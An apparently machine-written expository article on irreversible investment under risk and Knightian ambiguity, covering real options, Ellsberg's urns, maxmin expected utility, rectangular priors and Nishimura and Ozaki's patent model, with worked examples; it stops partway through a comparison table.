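# Irreversible investment under Knightian uncertainty and ambiguity aversion

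## Why can it pay to wait before an irreversible investment?

An irreversible investment commits money or other resources that the investor cannot later recover. A company that builds a steel mill is unlikely to get its money back if steel becomes cheap, because the only likely buyers are other steel companies, which cheap steel hurts too. Economists call such an outlay a sunk cost. Sunk costs would pose no special problem if the future were certain, so the theory of irreversible investment is mostly about when to invest under uncertainty.

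Real options theory, which took shape in the 1980s, treats an opportunity to invest as an asset with a value of its own, which the owner uses up by investing. Its standard models assume that the owner knows the probabilities exactly. Work on Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, concerns people who have only a rough idea of the probabilities, many of whom would rather bet on odds they know. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, combined the two in a model of a firm that holds a patent. They found that vaguer probabilities make the patent worth less and the firm slower to use it. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, found that in other circumstances the same dislike of unknown odds makes people act sooner. Both findings are departures from what an investor who knows the probabilities exactly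 would do, so that case comes first.

### Net present value and the option to invest

Under the textbook net-present-value rule, a firm invests whenever a project's net present value is positive. Net present value is the sum of the project's expected profits, each discounted to today at the interest rate, minus the project's cost. At 10 per cent interest, for example, $110 expected in a year is worth $100 today.

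Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a case where the net present value rule leads to the wrong choice. A widget factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 per cent interest, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now has a net present value of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has a one-half chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $1,650. That plan is worth 0.5 × 850 / 1.1 = $386 today, which is $86 more than building now.

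The ordinary rule fails here because it compares building now only with never building. McDonald and Siegel (1982) point out in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that investing today and investing tomorrow are mutually exclusive projects, so a firm should choose the one with the highest net present value. The ordinary rule would be right if the widget maker had to choose between today and never, or if it could always get its $800 back.

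An opportunity to invest therefore resembles a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. The cost of the factory corresponds to the fixed price, and the finished factory corresponds to the share. The option value is what the unused opportunity is worth if its holder follows the best plan for using it. In Pindyck's example, this is $386. The value of waiting is the option value minus the $300 net gain from investing at once, or $86. Building today gives up the option, so Pindyck counts its value as a cost. A factory built today then costs $800 + $386 = $1,186, more than the $1,100 it is worth.

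The gain from waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Pindyck supposes a futures market where the firm can sell widgets in advance at $100 each and so remove all the price risk. Building now would still be worth $300, compared with $386 for waiting. But waiting isn't always best, because the firm loses a year's revenue. If the factory cost less than $642, or if the chance of a price rise were above 0.88, the firm should build at once. Waiting also makes sense for less time when a rival is about to enter the market or a lease is about to run out.

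### Why more risk makes waiting worth more

The patent in Nishimura and Ozaki's opening example gives profits in two periods only, which makes the effect of risk easy to isolate. To use the patent, a firm has to build a factory, and the factory is useless for anything else. Let the cost be 100 and the interest rate 10 per cent. A factory built now earns 50 now, and in the next period it earns either 150 or 50, with equal probability. Building now is worth

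50 − 100 + (0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 50) / 1.1 = 40.9.

If the firm waits, it will build only after seeing that the later profit is 150, because a profit of 50 would not cover the cost. Waiting is worth

0.5 × (150 − 100) / 1.1 = 22.7.

The firm should build now. Next, move the two later profits apart, to 200 and 0. Their average is still 100. Economists call a change of this kind, which disperses the outcomes and leaves the mean alone, a mean-preserving spread, and they use it as a definition of an increase in risk. For a firm that cares only about expected profit, building now is still worth 40.9. Waiting is now worth

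0.5 × (200 − 100) / 1.1 = 45.5,

and the firm should wait. The option value has gone up from 40.9 to 45.5, and the value of waiting from nothing to about four and a half. The balance tips at later profits of 190 and 10, where the two plans are worth the same.

The spread adds 50 to the good outcome and takes 50 from the bad one. For a firm that has already built, the two changes cancel on average. A firm that has not built gets the extra 50 in the good outcome and loses nothing in the bad one, because it would stay out whether the profit were 50 or 0. McDonald and Siegel make the same point, that a large disappointment is as harmless as a small one to someone who can still decline.

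By waiting, the firm gives up today's profit of 50, and also the later profit if that turns out to be low. In return, it pays the 100 a period later in the good case and never pays it in the bad case. The high profit doesn't affect the comparison, since the firm collects it whether it builds now or later. Before the spread, the delay costs 72.7 in expected present value and saves 54.5. After the spread, it costs 50 and still saves 54.5. The waiting plan becomes more valuable because the good outcome improves, but the choice between building and waiting depends on how bad the bad outcome is and how likely it is.

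### The benchmark in continuous time

Most investors can wait for longer than one period, and news reaches them all the time. The usual model for this case goes back to McDonald and Siegel, and Dixit and Pindyck made it standard in their 1994 textbook on investment. In Nishimura and Ozaki's version the firm's patent never expires, and once the firm has built its factory it earns a flow of profit π that follows a geometric Brownian motion:

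dπ = μπ dt + σπ dB.

Over a short interval dt, profit grows at the average rate μ, the drift, and a random shock dB pushes it up or down. The volatility σ sets the size of the shocks. Both terms are proportional to π, so a large profit and a small one are subject to the same percentage changes. Let ρ be the firm's discount rate, and let it exceed μ, since otherwise the expected profits would add up to an infinite value. A factory in use is then worth

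W = π / (ρ − μ).

Because W is a fixed multiple of π, it has the same drift and volatility. The firm watches W and must choose when to pay the cost I.

An unused patent earns no profit. The only return on it is the expected rise in its own value, and for a firm that discounts at ρ this return must equal ρ times that value for as long as holding on is the right choice. If V(W) is the option value, this condition becomes the differential equation

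½σ²W²V″ + μWV′ − ρV = 0.

Risk enters through the σ² term. V curves upwards, so an upward shock to W adds more to the option value than an equal downward shock removes. Three boundary conditions complete the problem. A worthless project makes the option worthless, so V(0) = 0. At the threshold W*, the firm invests and exchanges the option for the net gain, so V(W*) = W* − I. The slopes of the option value and the net gain must also be equal there, so V′(W*) = 1, because otherwise the firm could do better with a slightly different threshold.

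The solution has the form V = AW^α, where A is a constant and α is the positive root of ½σ²α(α − 1) + μα − ρ = 0:

α = [−(μ − ½σ²) + √((μ − ½σ²)² + 2ρσ²)] / σ².

If one divides the value condition at W* by the slope condition, A drops out and leaves W*/α = W* − I. The threshold of project value is therefore

W* = αI / (α − 1).

If ρ is greater than μ, then α is greater than 1, so the firm waits until the project's value exceeds its cost by a definite margin. Pindyck uses a hedging argument from option pricing to derive an equation of the same form, with the riskless interest rate in place of ρ. This argument requires a traded asset that moves exactly in step with the project.

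McDonald and Siegel derive the threshold in another way, which makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose the firm fixes a target C and invests when the project's value first reaches it. If the project is now worth W, the expected discount factor is (W/C)^α, so the plan is worth (C − I)(W/C)^α. A higher target brings a larger gain, but the gain comes later and may never come. The threshold W* is the target that maximizes the plan's worth.

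With ρ = 0.10, μ = 0.02 and I = 100, the formulas give the following values.

| Volatility σ | α | Threshold of project value W* | Threshold of current profit | Option value at W = 100 | Option value at W = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.236 | 180.9 | 14.5 | 21.5 | 53.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.794 | 225.9 | 18.1 | 29.2 | 60.4 |

The threshold for current profit is W* times ρ − μ. Investing immediately in a project worth 150 yields a net gain of 50, but the option to invest is worth 53.2 at the lower volatility and 60.4 at the higher one. The option is valuable even when the project is worth exactly its cost and so has a net present value of zero. Some of the waiting is due to growth alone. If σ were zero and the drift still 0.02, the firm would wait until the project was worth 125, when current profit reaches 10 and covers a year's interest on the cost. Risk raises this threshold to 180.9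 at the lower volatility and 225.9 at the higher one.

Moderate assumptions can produce margins of this size. McDonald and Siegel show that when the drift is zero and the variance σ² equals the interest rate, a project's value must reach twice its cost before investing is optimal. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, this requires a volatility of about 14 per cent a year, less than the 20 per cent they give for the stock market. Their published article, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), also finds that for reasonable parameter values it is optimal to wait until benefits are twice the costs, with investors who are risk-averse but well diversified.

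The claim that risk raises the option value depends on W and the discount rate staying fixed as σ rises. McDonald and Siegel note that if a project's value moves with the stock market, more volatility also raises the return that risk-averse investors demand, which can outweigh the gain from being able to decline the project. Nishimura and Ozaki avoid this complication by assuming a risk-neutral firm, so risk aversion cannot explain the effects of ambiguity in their model.

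Under that condition, greater risk makes opportunities more valuable but makes their owners slower to use them. Pindyck illustrates this with the oil industry of the mid-1980s, when prices fell and became harder to predict. Companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, but they spent less on developing their fields and produced less. The episode fits the theory well, though Pindyck does not test this explanation against others.

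### Risk and ambiguity

In all these examples, the firm knows that good and bad news are equally likely, or it knows μ and σ. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, thought that businesses rarely have such knowledge. He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation or from past statistics, as it is to an insurer. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike others to be grouped with them. His best example was forming opinions about the future, which he thought guide most of what people do. Today, "risk" means uncertainty described by a single known probability distribution. When a person can name only a set of distributions, the uncertainty is called ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty.

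Knight wrote that when only a single instance is at issue, there is "no difference for conduct" between the two cases, because the person turns an opinion into odds and treats these like any other odds. If people always did this, ambiguity would add nothing to the theory of investment, since a firm unsure about the chance of good news would put its best guess into the formulas above.

The evidence against this came from a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Ellsberg described choices in which many reasonable people neither follow nor wish to follow Leonard Savage's theory, the leading account of rational choice at the time, which gives every event a single subjective probability. In one version, a person can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns, each with 100 balls that are red or black. The known urn holds 50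 of each colour, while the mix in the unknown urn is not given.

Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer the known urn. No single probability fits these choices. Let p be the probability a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. If they prefer the known urn when betting on red, p must be below one half, but if they also prefer it when betting on black, 1 − p must be below one half, which puts p above one half. Risk aversion does not explain these choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

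Ellsberg's subjects were largely economists and statisticians, and he gave them time to reconsider their choices. Some kept to Savage's theory, while others, including Savage himself, violated it and stood by their choices. A minority preferred the urn with unknown probabilities, which Ellsberg thought no less reasonable. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known over unknown probabilities when other things are equal, is thus common but not universal. According to Ellsberg, ambiguity-averse people choose as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they do not really expect the worst.

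### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this attitude into an exact rule. The person has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, or prior, and so works with a set of priors C, which contains every distribution that he or she treats as plausible. The value of an option f is its lowest expected utility over that set,

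J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where u is the utility of an outcome and E_P is the expectation under the prior P. The person then chooses the option for which this minimum is highest, hence the name maxmin. The prior that produces the minimum is the worst-case prior for that option.

A risk-neutral person thinks the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected payoff of a $100 bet on red is then between $40 and $60, so its maxmin value is $40. The same bet on black is also worth $40, but its worst-case prior gives red a probability of 0.6. Either bet on the known urn is worth $50. The person can prefer the known urn for both colors without contradicting himself, because the maxmin rule allows a different worst-case prior for each bet.

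Such a person also gains from hedging. Splitting a stake equally between red and black from the unknown urn pays $50 whichever colour is drawn, while a full stake on either colour is worth only $40 to them. More generally, under Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom, a person who is indifferent between two options must find any mixture of them at least as good as either. Their certainty-independence axiom requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same sure prize. The usual independence axiom is stronger because it allows mixing with any option, and Gilboa and Schmeidler object that it ignores hedging. They prove that a person who satisfies their two axioms and some ordinary requirements, such as transitivity and continuity, behaves exactly like someone who applies the maxmin rule to some set of priors. The person's choices also determine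 that set uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between all options.

The rule's caution depends on the set of priors. With a single prior, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If the set includes every mix from 0 to 100 red balls, a bet on red from the unknown urn is worth nothing. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 comes closer to the moderate caution that Ellsberg described. The theorem does not specify how wide the set should be. In the dynamic model that Miao and Wang use, the sets of probabilities reflect both how ambiguous the situation is and how much the person dislikes ambiguity. If someone values the bet on red at $40, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether the person knows very little about the urn or knows a fair amount but is very averse to the remaining doubt.

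The urn bet is also simpler than an investment because one draw settles it. A firm that waits will choose again after seeing some of the outcome, so it needs a set of priors that also covers later dates.

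## How is a plan over time valued with a set of probabilities?

A plan to wait always includes a later choice. Someone with a single prior can settle that choice in advance, because the planned action will still be best when news arrives and she revises the prior by Bayes' rule. Someone who follows the maxmin rule may prefer a different action once news arrives, even if the plan provided for that news.

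### Plans that their makers reject

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, demonstrate the problem with another of Ellsberg's urns. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or green in an unknown mix. Suppose a bettor thinks there could be anywhere from 15 to 45 blue balls, and has to choose between two bets that each pay $90 if they win. A bet on blue or green covers 60 balls whatever the mix, so it is worth $60. A bet on red or green covers only 45 balls in the worst case, when 15 balls are green, so it is worth $45. The bettor picks blue or green, as one would expect of someone who prefers known odds.

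Suppose someone draws the ball and, before showing it, tells the bettor whether it is green. If it is, both bets have won. If it isn't, she revises each of her priors by Bayes' rule, which amounts to removing the green balls from the urn. That leaves 30 red balls and between 15 and 45 blue ones. The lowest probability of red is then 30/75 and the lowest probability of blue is 15/45, so the bet on red or green is worth $36, the bet on blue or green is worth $30, and she will switch to red or green if she can. She chose blue or green at the start, even though she could have worked out then that she would like red or green at least as much after either piece of news.

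The reversal happens because she loses a hedge. At the start, her bet won on both blue and green, so extra green balls would have made up for a shortage of blue ones. Once she knows that the ball isn't green, her bet wins only on blue, and she doesn't know how many blue balls there are.

The same thing can happen to someone deciding when to act. *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) gives an example of an optimal stopping problem, in which a person chooses when to take a one-time payoff. A price moves twice, up or down each time. The person can stop now and receive x, stop after the first move and receive 3 if it was up or 1 if it was down, or wait until the end. At the end she receives 6 if the two moves went in opposite directions and nothing if they went the same way. She believes the chance of an upward move is either 1/3 at both steps or 2/3 at both steps.

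The chance of two opposite moves is 4/9 under either prior, so a plan to wait until the end is worth 6 × 4/9 = 2.67. If x is 2.5, that plan is the best one. But if the first move is up, waiting pays only if the next move is down, which has a probability of 1/3 in the worst case. Waiting is then worth 2 and stopping pays 3, so she stops. She therefore follows a different plan, to stop after an upward move and wait after a downward one, which is worth only 2.33 at the start. If she had foreseen this, she would have taken the 2.5.

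### Valuing one step at a time

Larry Epstein and Tan Wang proposed a way round this in 1994. Instead of starting with priors about the whole future, the person has, at each date and after each possible history, a set of one-step-ahead probabilities, which concern only what happens next. Miao and Wang, who use this model, write the value at date t of a stream of payoffs c as

V_t = u(c_t) + β · min over q in P_t of E_q[V_{t+1}].

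Here u(c_t) is the utility of the current payoff, β is the discount factor and P_t is the set of one-step-ahead probabilities at date t. The equation is solved backwards from the last date, where no uncertainty remains, using the lowest expected value of V_{t+1} over P_t at each step. If two plans have the same current payoff and one will be at least as good as the other whatever news arrives, it is also at least as good today, because raising V_{t+1} in every outcome cannot lower V_t. Economists call this property dynamic consistency.

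In Riedel's example, the chance of an upward move can now be 1/3 or 2/3 at each step separately. After an upward move the person stops and receives 3, and after a downward move she waits, which is worth 2. The worst case for the first move is a 1/3 chance of going up, so not stopping at once is worth 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 2.33. She therefore stops at once when x is 2.5. The value of waiting until the end has fallen from 2.67 to 2, because each branch can now have its own worst-case probability. The worst-case chance of an upward move is 2/3 after the price has gone up and 1/3 after it has gone down.

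Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, however, has one set of priors and takes one minimum. Epstein and Schneider worked out which sets of priors about the whole future give the same values as the step-by-step calculation. They call these sets rectangular. Suppose that at the next date the person will learn whether an event F has happened or not. The set is rectangular if, for any three priors m, p and p′ in it, it also contains the prior

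m(F) · p(· | F) + m(not F) · p′(· | not F).

This prior uses m for the chance of F, p for beliefs about what follows if F occurs, and p′ for beliefs about what follows if it does not. The same condition must hold at every later date. A single prior always meets it, since m, p and p′ are then the same. The original two priors in Riedel's example do not meet it, because neither has a 1/3 chance of going up at the first step and a 2/3 chance at the second.

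Epstein and Schneider prove that a person who satisfies the maxmin axioms at every date and after every history is dynamically consistent exactly when her set of priors is rectangular and she updates each prior by Bayes' rule. This parallels a familiar result for expected utility, where dynamic consistency requires updating the single prior by Bayes' rule. Epstein and Schneider's result also settles how to update a set of priors, which theorists had not agreed on. A modeller can choose any one-step-ahead sets, because each choice generates exactly one rectangular set of priors. Miao and Wang therefore start from the one-step-ahead sets.

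### What the repair costs

Any set of priors can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but the person may not believe the added priors. In the urn example, the chance that the ball is not green is 75/90 if there are 45 blue balls. If there are 15 blue balls, two thirds of the balls that are not green are red. Combining these two probabilities gives an urn with 50 red balls, 25 blue and 15 green. The bettor knows there are 30 red balls, but the smallest rectangular set that contains her priors includes this urn and also one with only 18 red balls.

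With the extra priors, the bet on blue or green covers only 40 balls in the urn just described, so its value drops from $60 to $40. The bet on red or green is still worth $45, so she now prefers it from the beginning. She no longer contradicts herself, but she also no longer chooses the bet with known odds, the choice that the maxmin rule was meant to explain.

Whether there is a conflict depends on the order in which information arrives. If the bettor were told whether the ball is red, instead of whether it is green, her original priors would already be rectangular. She would choose blue or green at the start and have no reason to regret the plan.

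Epstein and Schneider defend the repair by distinguishing the set of probability laws that a person thinks possible from the set of priors that describes her choices. The second set also reflects how she reasons backwards from the future, and it can be larger. They accept that dynamic consistency is a doubtful requirement in the urn problem, but they find it natural where people think about the future one step at a time, as in much of finance and macroeconomics. They know of no case in those settings where the added priors lead to strange choices, though they cannot prove that none exists.

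The defence is weaker for an investor like the one in Riedel's example, who thinks the odds are unknown but fixed. The rectangular set lets the odds change at every step, in whichever direction hurts her current plan. A firm that believes its market has a constant but unknown growth rate is therefore more cautious than its beliefs warrant. It also cannot learn the rate from experience unless the modeller makes the one-step-ahead sets shrink as evidence comes in.

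Other ways of restoring consistency keep the original priors. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) does so in a similar urn problem through the choice of updating rule. Robust control, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics, revises the priors in a way that depends on the plan chosen at the start. Epstein and Schneider point out that a person who revises her priors this way will carry out that plan, although she may still reverse her ranking of other plans. Hill (2020) argues that the standard definition of dynamic consistency is a mistake, and that a better one removes the conflict with ambiguity aversion. The theory of investment timing has mostly used rectangular sets, largely because they allow a modeller to work backwards from the last date.

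### Two standard sets of priors

A modeller still has to say how wide the one-step-ahead sets are. One common choice is epsilon-contamination. The person has a reference distribution P₀ but gives it a weight of only 1 − ε, and the remaining weight can go to any distribution Q whatever:

{(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, for every possible Q}.

The worst Q puts all its weight on the worst outcome. The maxmin value of an option is therefore 1 − ε times its expected payoff under P₀, plus ε times its lowest possible payoff. For the unknown urn with two colours, if P₀ is an even split and ε is 0.2, the probability of red has the earlier range of 0.4 to 0.6. In their two-period patent example, Nishimura and Ozaki let the probability run from ½ − ε to ½ + ε, so the same range corresponds to an ε of 0.1.

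Over several periods, the modeller has to contaminate each one-step-ahead distribution separately. Contaminating the distribution of the whole future once does not produce a rectangular set, because the ε weight used to make one branch as bad as possible is then unavailable for another.

*Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time* (Chen and Epstein, 2002) introduced kappa-ignorance, the set of priors usually used in models where profit changes continuously. Every prior in the set agrees with the reference distribution about which events have zero probability, a property called mutual absolute continuity. The person can therefore doubt the drift of a Brownian motion but not its volatility.

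One can compute the volatility of the process from a single path. The sum of the squared percentage changes in profit over a year converges to σ² as the intervals between observations shrink. With probability one, this limit is 0.04 under a prior with volatility 0.2 and 0.09 under a prior with volatility 0.3. Each prior gives zero probability to an outcome that is certain under the other, so they can't both belong to the set. One can only estimate the drift, and even a perfect record of T years leaves a standard error of σ/√T.

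A coin-tossing version shows what happens to the drift. Suppose that in each short interval dt a shock moves profit up or down by σ√dt, in percentage terms, with equal probability. Now lower the probability of an upward shock from ½ to ½(1 − θ√dt). The average shock was zero and becomes

σ√dt × (−θ√dt) = −σθ dt.

The variance changes from σ²dt to σ²dt − σ²θ²dt². As the interval shrinks, the second term becomes negligible relative to the first. Changing the odds therefore lowers the drift by σθ and leaves the volatility unchanged.

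Girsanov's theorem gives the exact statement. Start with the profit process from the benchmark model,

dπ = μπ dt + σπ dB,

where B is a Brownian motion under the reference distribution. Nishimura and Ozaki set out how every other admissible prior comes from a process θ, called a density generator, which multiplies the probability of each path up to date T by

z_T = exp(−∫θ dB − ½∫θ² dt).

Under the new prior B is no longer a Brownian motion, because it tends to drift down at the rate θ. Adding the lost drift back gives a process B^θ, with dB^θ = dB + θ dt, that is a Brownian motion under the new prior. Substituting dB = dB^θ − θ dt into the equation for profit gives

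dπ = (μ − σθ)π dt + σπ dB^θ.

Profit itself has not changed. The equation describes the same paths as seen by someone who holds a different prior.

Under kappa-ignorance, θ can take any value between −κ and κ at every moment, and its value can depend on time and past events. This freedom makes the set of probabilities rectangular. The drift can lie anywhere from μ − κσ to μ + κσ. With μ = 0.02, σ = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, it lies between 0 and 0.04. If σ rises to 0.3, the range widens to between −0.01 and 0.05. Raising σ while holding κ fixed therefore increases both risk and ambiguity about the drift.

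The size of κ can be judged by comparing κσ, the doubt about the drift, with the standard error of the drift estimate. The two are equal when the estimate uses T = 1/κ² years of data, whatever the volatility. A κ of 0.1 therefore matches one standard error after 100 years of data, and a κ of 0.2 matches one after 25 years. Few firms have records that long for a new product, so values of this size are not unreasonably large.

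### When to stop under a set of priors

Riedel shows that, once the set of priors is rectangular, the ordinary method for solving stopping problems works again. Let X_t be the payoff from stopping at date t, and let T be the last date. Set U_T = X_T and then work backwards with

U_t = max{X_t, min over P of E_P[U_{t+1}]},

where the expectation uses everything known at date t. U_t is the value of the problem at date t, and it is optimal to stop as soon as U_t equals X_t. The payoff X_t is something the person knows when she stops. If stopping brings a stream of uncertain profits, as building a factory does, X_t is the maxmin value of that stream. Because the set is rectangular, she can value the stream first and choose the timing afterwards without changing the answer.

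Besides rectangularity, the theorem requires that payoffs be bounded and that the priors assign zero probability to the same events up to any finite date. The set of priors must also be compact in a technical sense, which ensures that it contains a worst-case prior and does not merely approach one. If there is no last date, the same backward equation holds, and the finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon value as the horizon lengthens. The stopping rule is then optimal as long as every prior in the set implies that the person will eventually stop.

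Riedel also confirms a result that other mathematicians had reached by different routes. For any problem, the set contains one prior P* under which an ordinary expected-value maximizer would get the same value and could use the same stopping rule. Joining the worst one-step-ahead probabilities from each date gives P*, and rectangularity guarantees that P* belongs to the set. An observer who watched a person solve a single stopping problem therefore could not tell ambiguity aversion from plain pessimism. But P* depends on the payoffs, so the same person may act on a different P* in another problem, and no single prior could then explain both choices.

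The theorem is most useful when one can find P* without solving the whole problem. This is easy when the payoff always rises with the uncertain quantity. If that quantity is a price, the worst case at the second-to-last date is the lowest probability of an upward move. The value at that date also rises with the price, so the same argument applies at each earlier date. The problem therefore reduces to ordinary stopping under one fixed worst-case prior.

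Riedel illustrates this with a driver who wants to park near a pier and can't see which spaces ahead are free. The worst case is always that a space is free with the lowest probability she considers possible, p. Her best rule is to take the first free space once she is within r places of the pier, where r is the smallest number for which (1 − p)^(r+1) is at most ½. If she thinks that between 1 and 2 per cent of spaces are free, she starts looking 68 places away. If she were sure that 2 per cent were free, she would start 34 places away.

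Alvarez and Christensen (2019), in *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity*, extend the reduction to two uncertain quantities. For example, if a project's payoff rises with its revenue and falls with its cost, the worst case combines the lowest drift for revenue with the highest drift for cost, and both drifts stay fixed over time.

For continuous time in general, Cheng and Riedel (2012), in *Optimal stopping under ambiguity in continuous time*, derive a differential equation for the value of waiting to act, with an extra term that comes from ambiguity aversion. Under kappa-ignorance, for an option on a project whose worth W follows a geometric Brownian motion, it takes the form

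½σ²W²V″ + μWV′ − κσW|V′| − ρV = 0.

The extra third term appears because the worst case is θ = κ where V rises with W and θ = −κ where V falls. If V rises with W everywhere, |V′| equals V′, and the equation is the benchmark equation with μ − κσ in place of μ. The formulas for α and the threshold of project value then hold with the same substitution, which is how Nishimura and Ozaki solve their patent model. An option to sell a project for a fixed sum loses value as W rises, so the worst-case drift of W is μ + κσ.

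Some payoffs rise over part of the range and fall over the rest. Riedel (2009), in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*, gives the example of barrier options, financial contracts that come into force or lapse when a price reaches a set level. For these options, the worst-case prior changes over time, and one has to find it together with the stopping rule.

Such problems can seldom be solved with a formula, so recent work looks for numerical methods. Ye, Wong and Park (2025), in *Robust Exploratory Stopping Under Ambiguity in Reinforcement Learning*, train a program by trial and error to solve worst-case stopping problems. At first the program stops at random, and is more likely to stop the more the payoff from stopping exceeds the estimated value of going on. It then re-estimates that value under the worst case and adjusts the odds of stopping. Ye and colleagues prove that the stopping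 time approaches the optimal one under ambiguity as they reduce the randomness and tighten the approximation. In tests on options to buy and sell assets, including options on several assets at once, the estimates converged at several levels of ambiguity. Like kappa-ignorance, the method can't represent doubt about volatility, because all its priors must assign zero probability to any event that has zero probability under one reference distribution.

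## Why does ambiguity lower a patent's value yet delay its use?

Nishimura and Ozaki released their patent model as a working paper in 2002 and published it in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007. In both versions, they find that greater risk raises the patent's value, while greater ambiguity lowers it. In the working paper, they also find that either one makes the firm delay building its factory. The two results on ambiguity look hard to reconcile, because the firm might seem to have less reason to hold on to an option that has lost value.

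### A vague chance of a boom

In the two-period version of the model, a factory costs 100 and earns 50 now. In the next period it earns 150 in a boom or 50 in a slump, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. With an even chance of a boom, building now is worth 40.9 and waiting is worth 22.7. Suppose the firm thinks instead that the chance of a boom could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. Both plans pay more in a boom than in a slump, so a chance of 0.05 is the worst case for both. Building now is then worth

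50 − 100 + (0.05 × 150 + 0.95 × 50) / 1.1 = 0,

and waiting is worth

0.05 × (150 − 100) / 1.1 = 2.3.

The option value has dropped from 40.9 to 2.3, and the firm has switched from building to waiting.

Worse odds hurt a firm that builds now more than a firm that waits. A firm that has built makes 100 less in a slump than in a boom. A firm that has waited makes only 50 less, because it would gain 50 by building in a boom and can avoid a loss in a slump by not building. Each percentage-point drop in the chance of a boom therefore lowers the value of building now by 0.91 and the value of waiting by 0.45. Nishimura and Ozaki attribute the difference to the possibility of not investing at all, which is worth the same however badly the factory would do.

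If p is the lowest chance of a boom that the firm considers plausible, building now is worth more than waiting by

50 − 100 + (50 + 50p) / 1.1.

This is negative when p is below 0.1. The boom profit of 150 cancels out, as it did in the comparison under risk, so the result depends only on the slump. A mean-preserving spread favours waiting because it makes the slump worse, while ambiguity favours waiting because the firm must allow for a higher probability of a slump.

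Only a great deal of ambiguity would make the firm in this example wait, because at even odds building now is worth much more than waiting. If the factory earned 35 today instead of 50, building now would be worth 25.9 at even odds, compared with 22.7 for waiting. Any range of probabilities wider than 0.43 to 0.57 would then make the firm wait.

### The patent in continuous time

In the continuous-time version, profit π follows the geometric Brownian motion of the benchmark model. Under kappa-ignorance, the firm thinks the drift could be anywhere from μ − κσ to μ + κσ at each moment. To decide when to build, it first needs to know what a factory in use is worth.

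Under the prior generated by a process θ, profit at a date s years from now is

π_s = π exp[(μ − ½σ²)s − σ∫θ du + σB^θ_s],

where B^θ is a Brownian motion under that prior. Since θ never exceeds κ, putting κ in its place makes the exponent as low as it can be. The lowest expected profit at date s is therefore π exp[(μ − κσ)s]. The same prior, with θ always equal to κ, gives the lowest expected profit at every date, so it is also the worst case for the whole stream. Discounting at ρ and adding up gives the value of a factory in use:

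W = π / (ρ − μ + κσ).

The firm can now compare building with waiting a little longer. The option value satisfies

V = max{W − I, V + min E[dV] − ρV dt},

where the minimum is over the set of priors. As long as waiting is the better choice, the lowest expected gain from holding the patent must equal the return that the firm requires, so min E[dV] = ρV dt. By Itô's lemma, the rule for how a function of a random process changes, the expected gain under a given θ is

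E[dV] = [½σ²W²V″ + (μ − σθ)WV′] dt.

Nishimura and Ozaki conjecture that V rises with W. The minimum is then at θ = κ, and the condition becomes

½σ²W²V″ + (μ − κσ)WV′ − ρV = 0.

The boundary conditions are those of the benchmark: V(0) = 0, V(W*) = W* − I and V′(W*) = 1. Every solution of the equation is a sum of two powers of W, one positive and one negative. The condition V(0) = 0 rules out the negative power, which would become infinite as W approached zero. The other two conditions then give

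W* = αI / (α − 1) and V(W) = (W* − I)(W/W*)^α for W below W*,

with

α = [−(μ − κσ − ½σ²) + √((μ − κσ − ½σ²)² + 2ρσ²)] / σ².

This V rises with W, which confirms the conjecture. Ambiguity affects V by changing both α and the W that corresponds to a given profit.

### The infinite horizon

These formulas are for a patent that never expires. In the working paper, Nishimura and Ozaki first value the factory for a patent with an expiry date, then let that date go to infinity and assume that the same relations hold in the limit. The usual form of Girsanov's theorem covers only finite horizons, as Trojanowska and Kort (2010) also point out in *The Worst Case for Real Options*. With an endless record of profits, one could calculate the drift exactly, so two priors with different constant drifts would disagree about which events have zero probability.

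The firm can value profits date by date, and since each date is only finitely far away, the formula for W still holds. No plan for using the patent can have a maxmin value above V, because V is the most any plan earns under the lowest drift. Waiting until the project's value reaches W* earns at least V under every prior, because with a higher drift the value gets there sooner and the firm collects the same gain, W* − I, earlier. If the value never reaches W*, the firm pays and receives nothing. The lowest drift is therefore the worst case for this plan, and V is its maxmin value.

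In *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020) prove a similar result for a firm that can add capacity at any time but never remove it. Over an infinite horizon, the worst case is again the lowest drift. The firm keeps its capacity at or above a fixed multiple of an index of economic conditions. More ambiguity lowers this multiple, so the firm needs better conditions before it will expand to a given size. The proof requires the discount rate ρ to exceed μ + κσ + ½(σ + κ)², which is 14 per cent when μ is 0.02 and both σ and κ are 0.2, while the argument for the patent requires only ρ > μ.

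### Three cases compared

The table below gives results for a firm that would currently earn a profit of 10 a year if it had a factory, with ρ = 0.10, μ = 0.02 and I = 100. A κ of 0.2 means that the firm allows for an error in the drift as large as the standard error of an estimate from 25 years of data.

| | Base case | More risk | More ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility σ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
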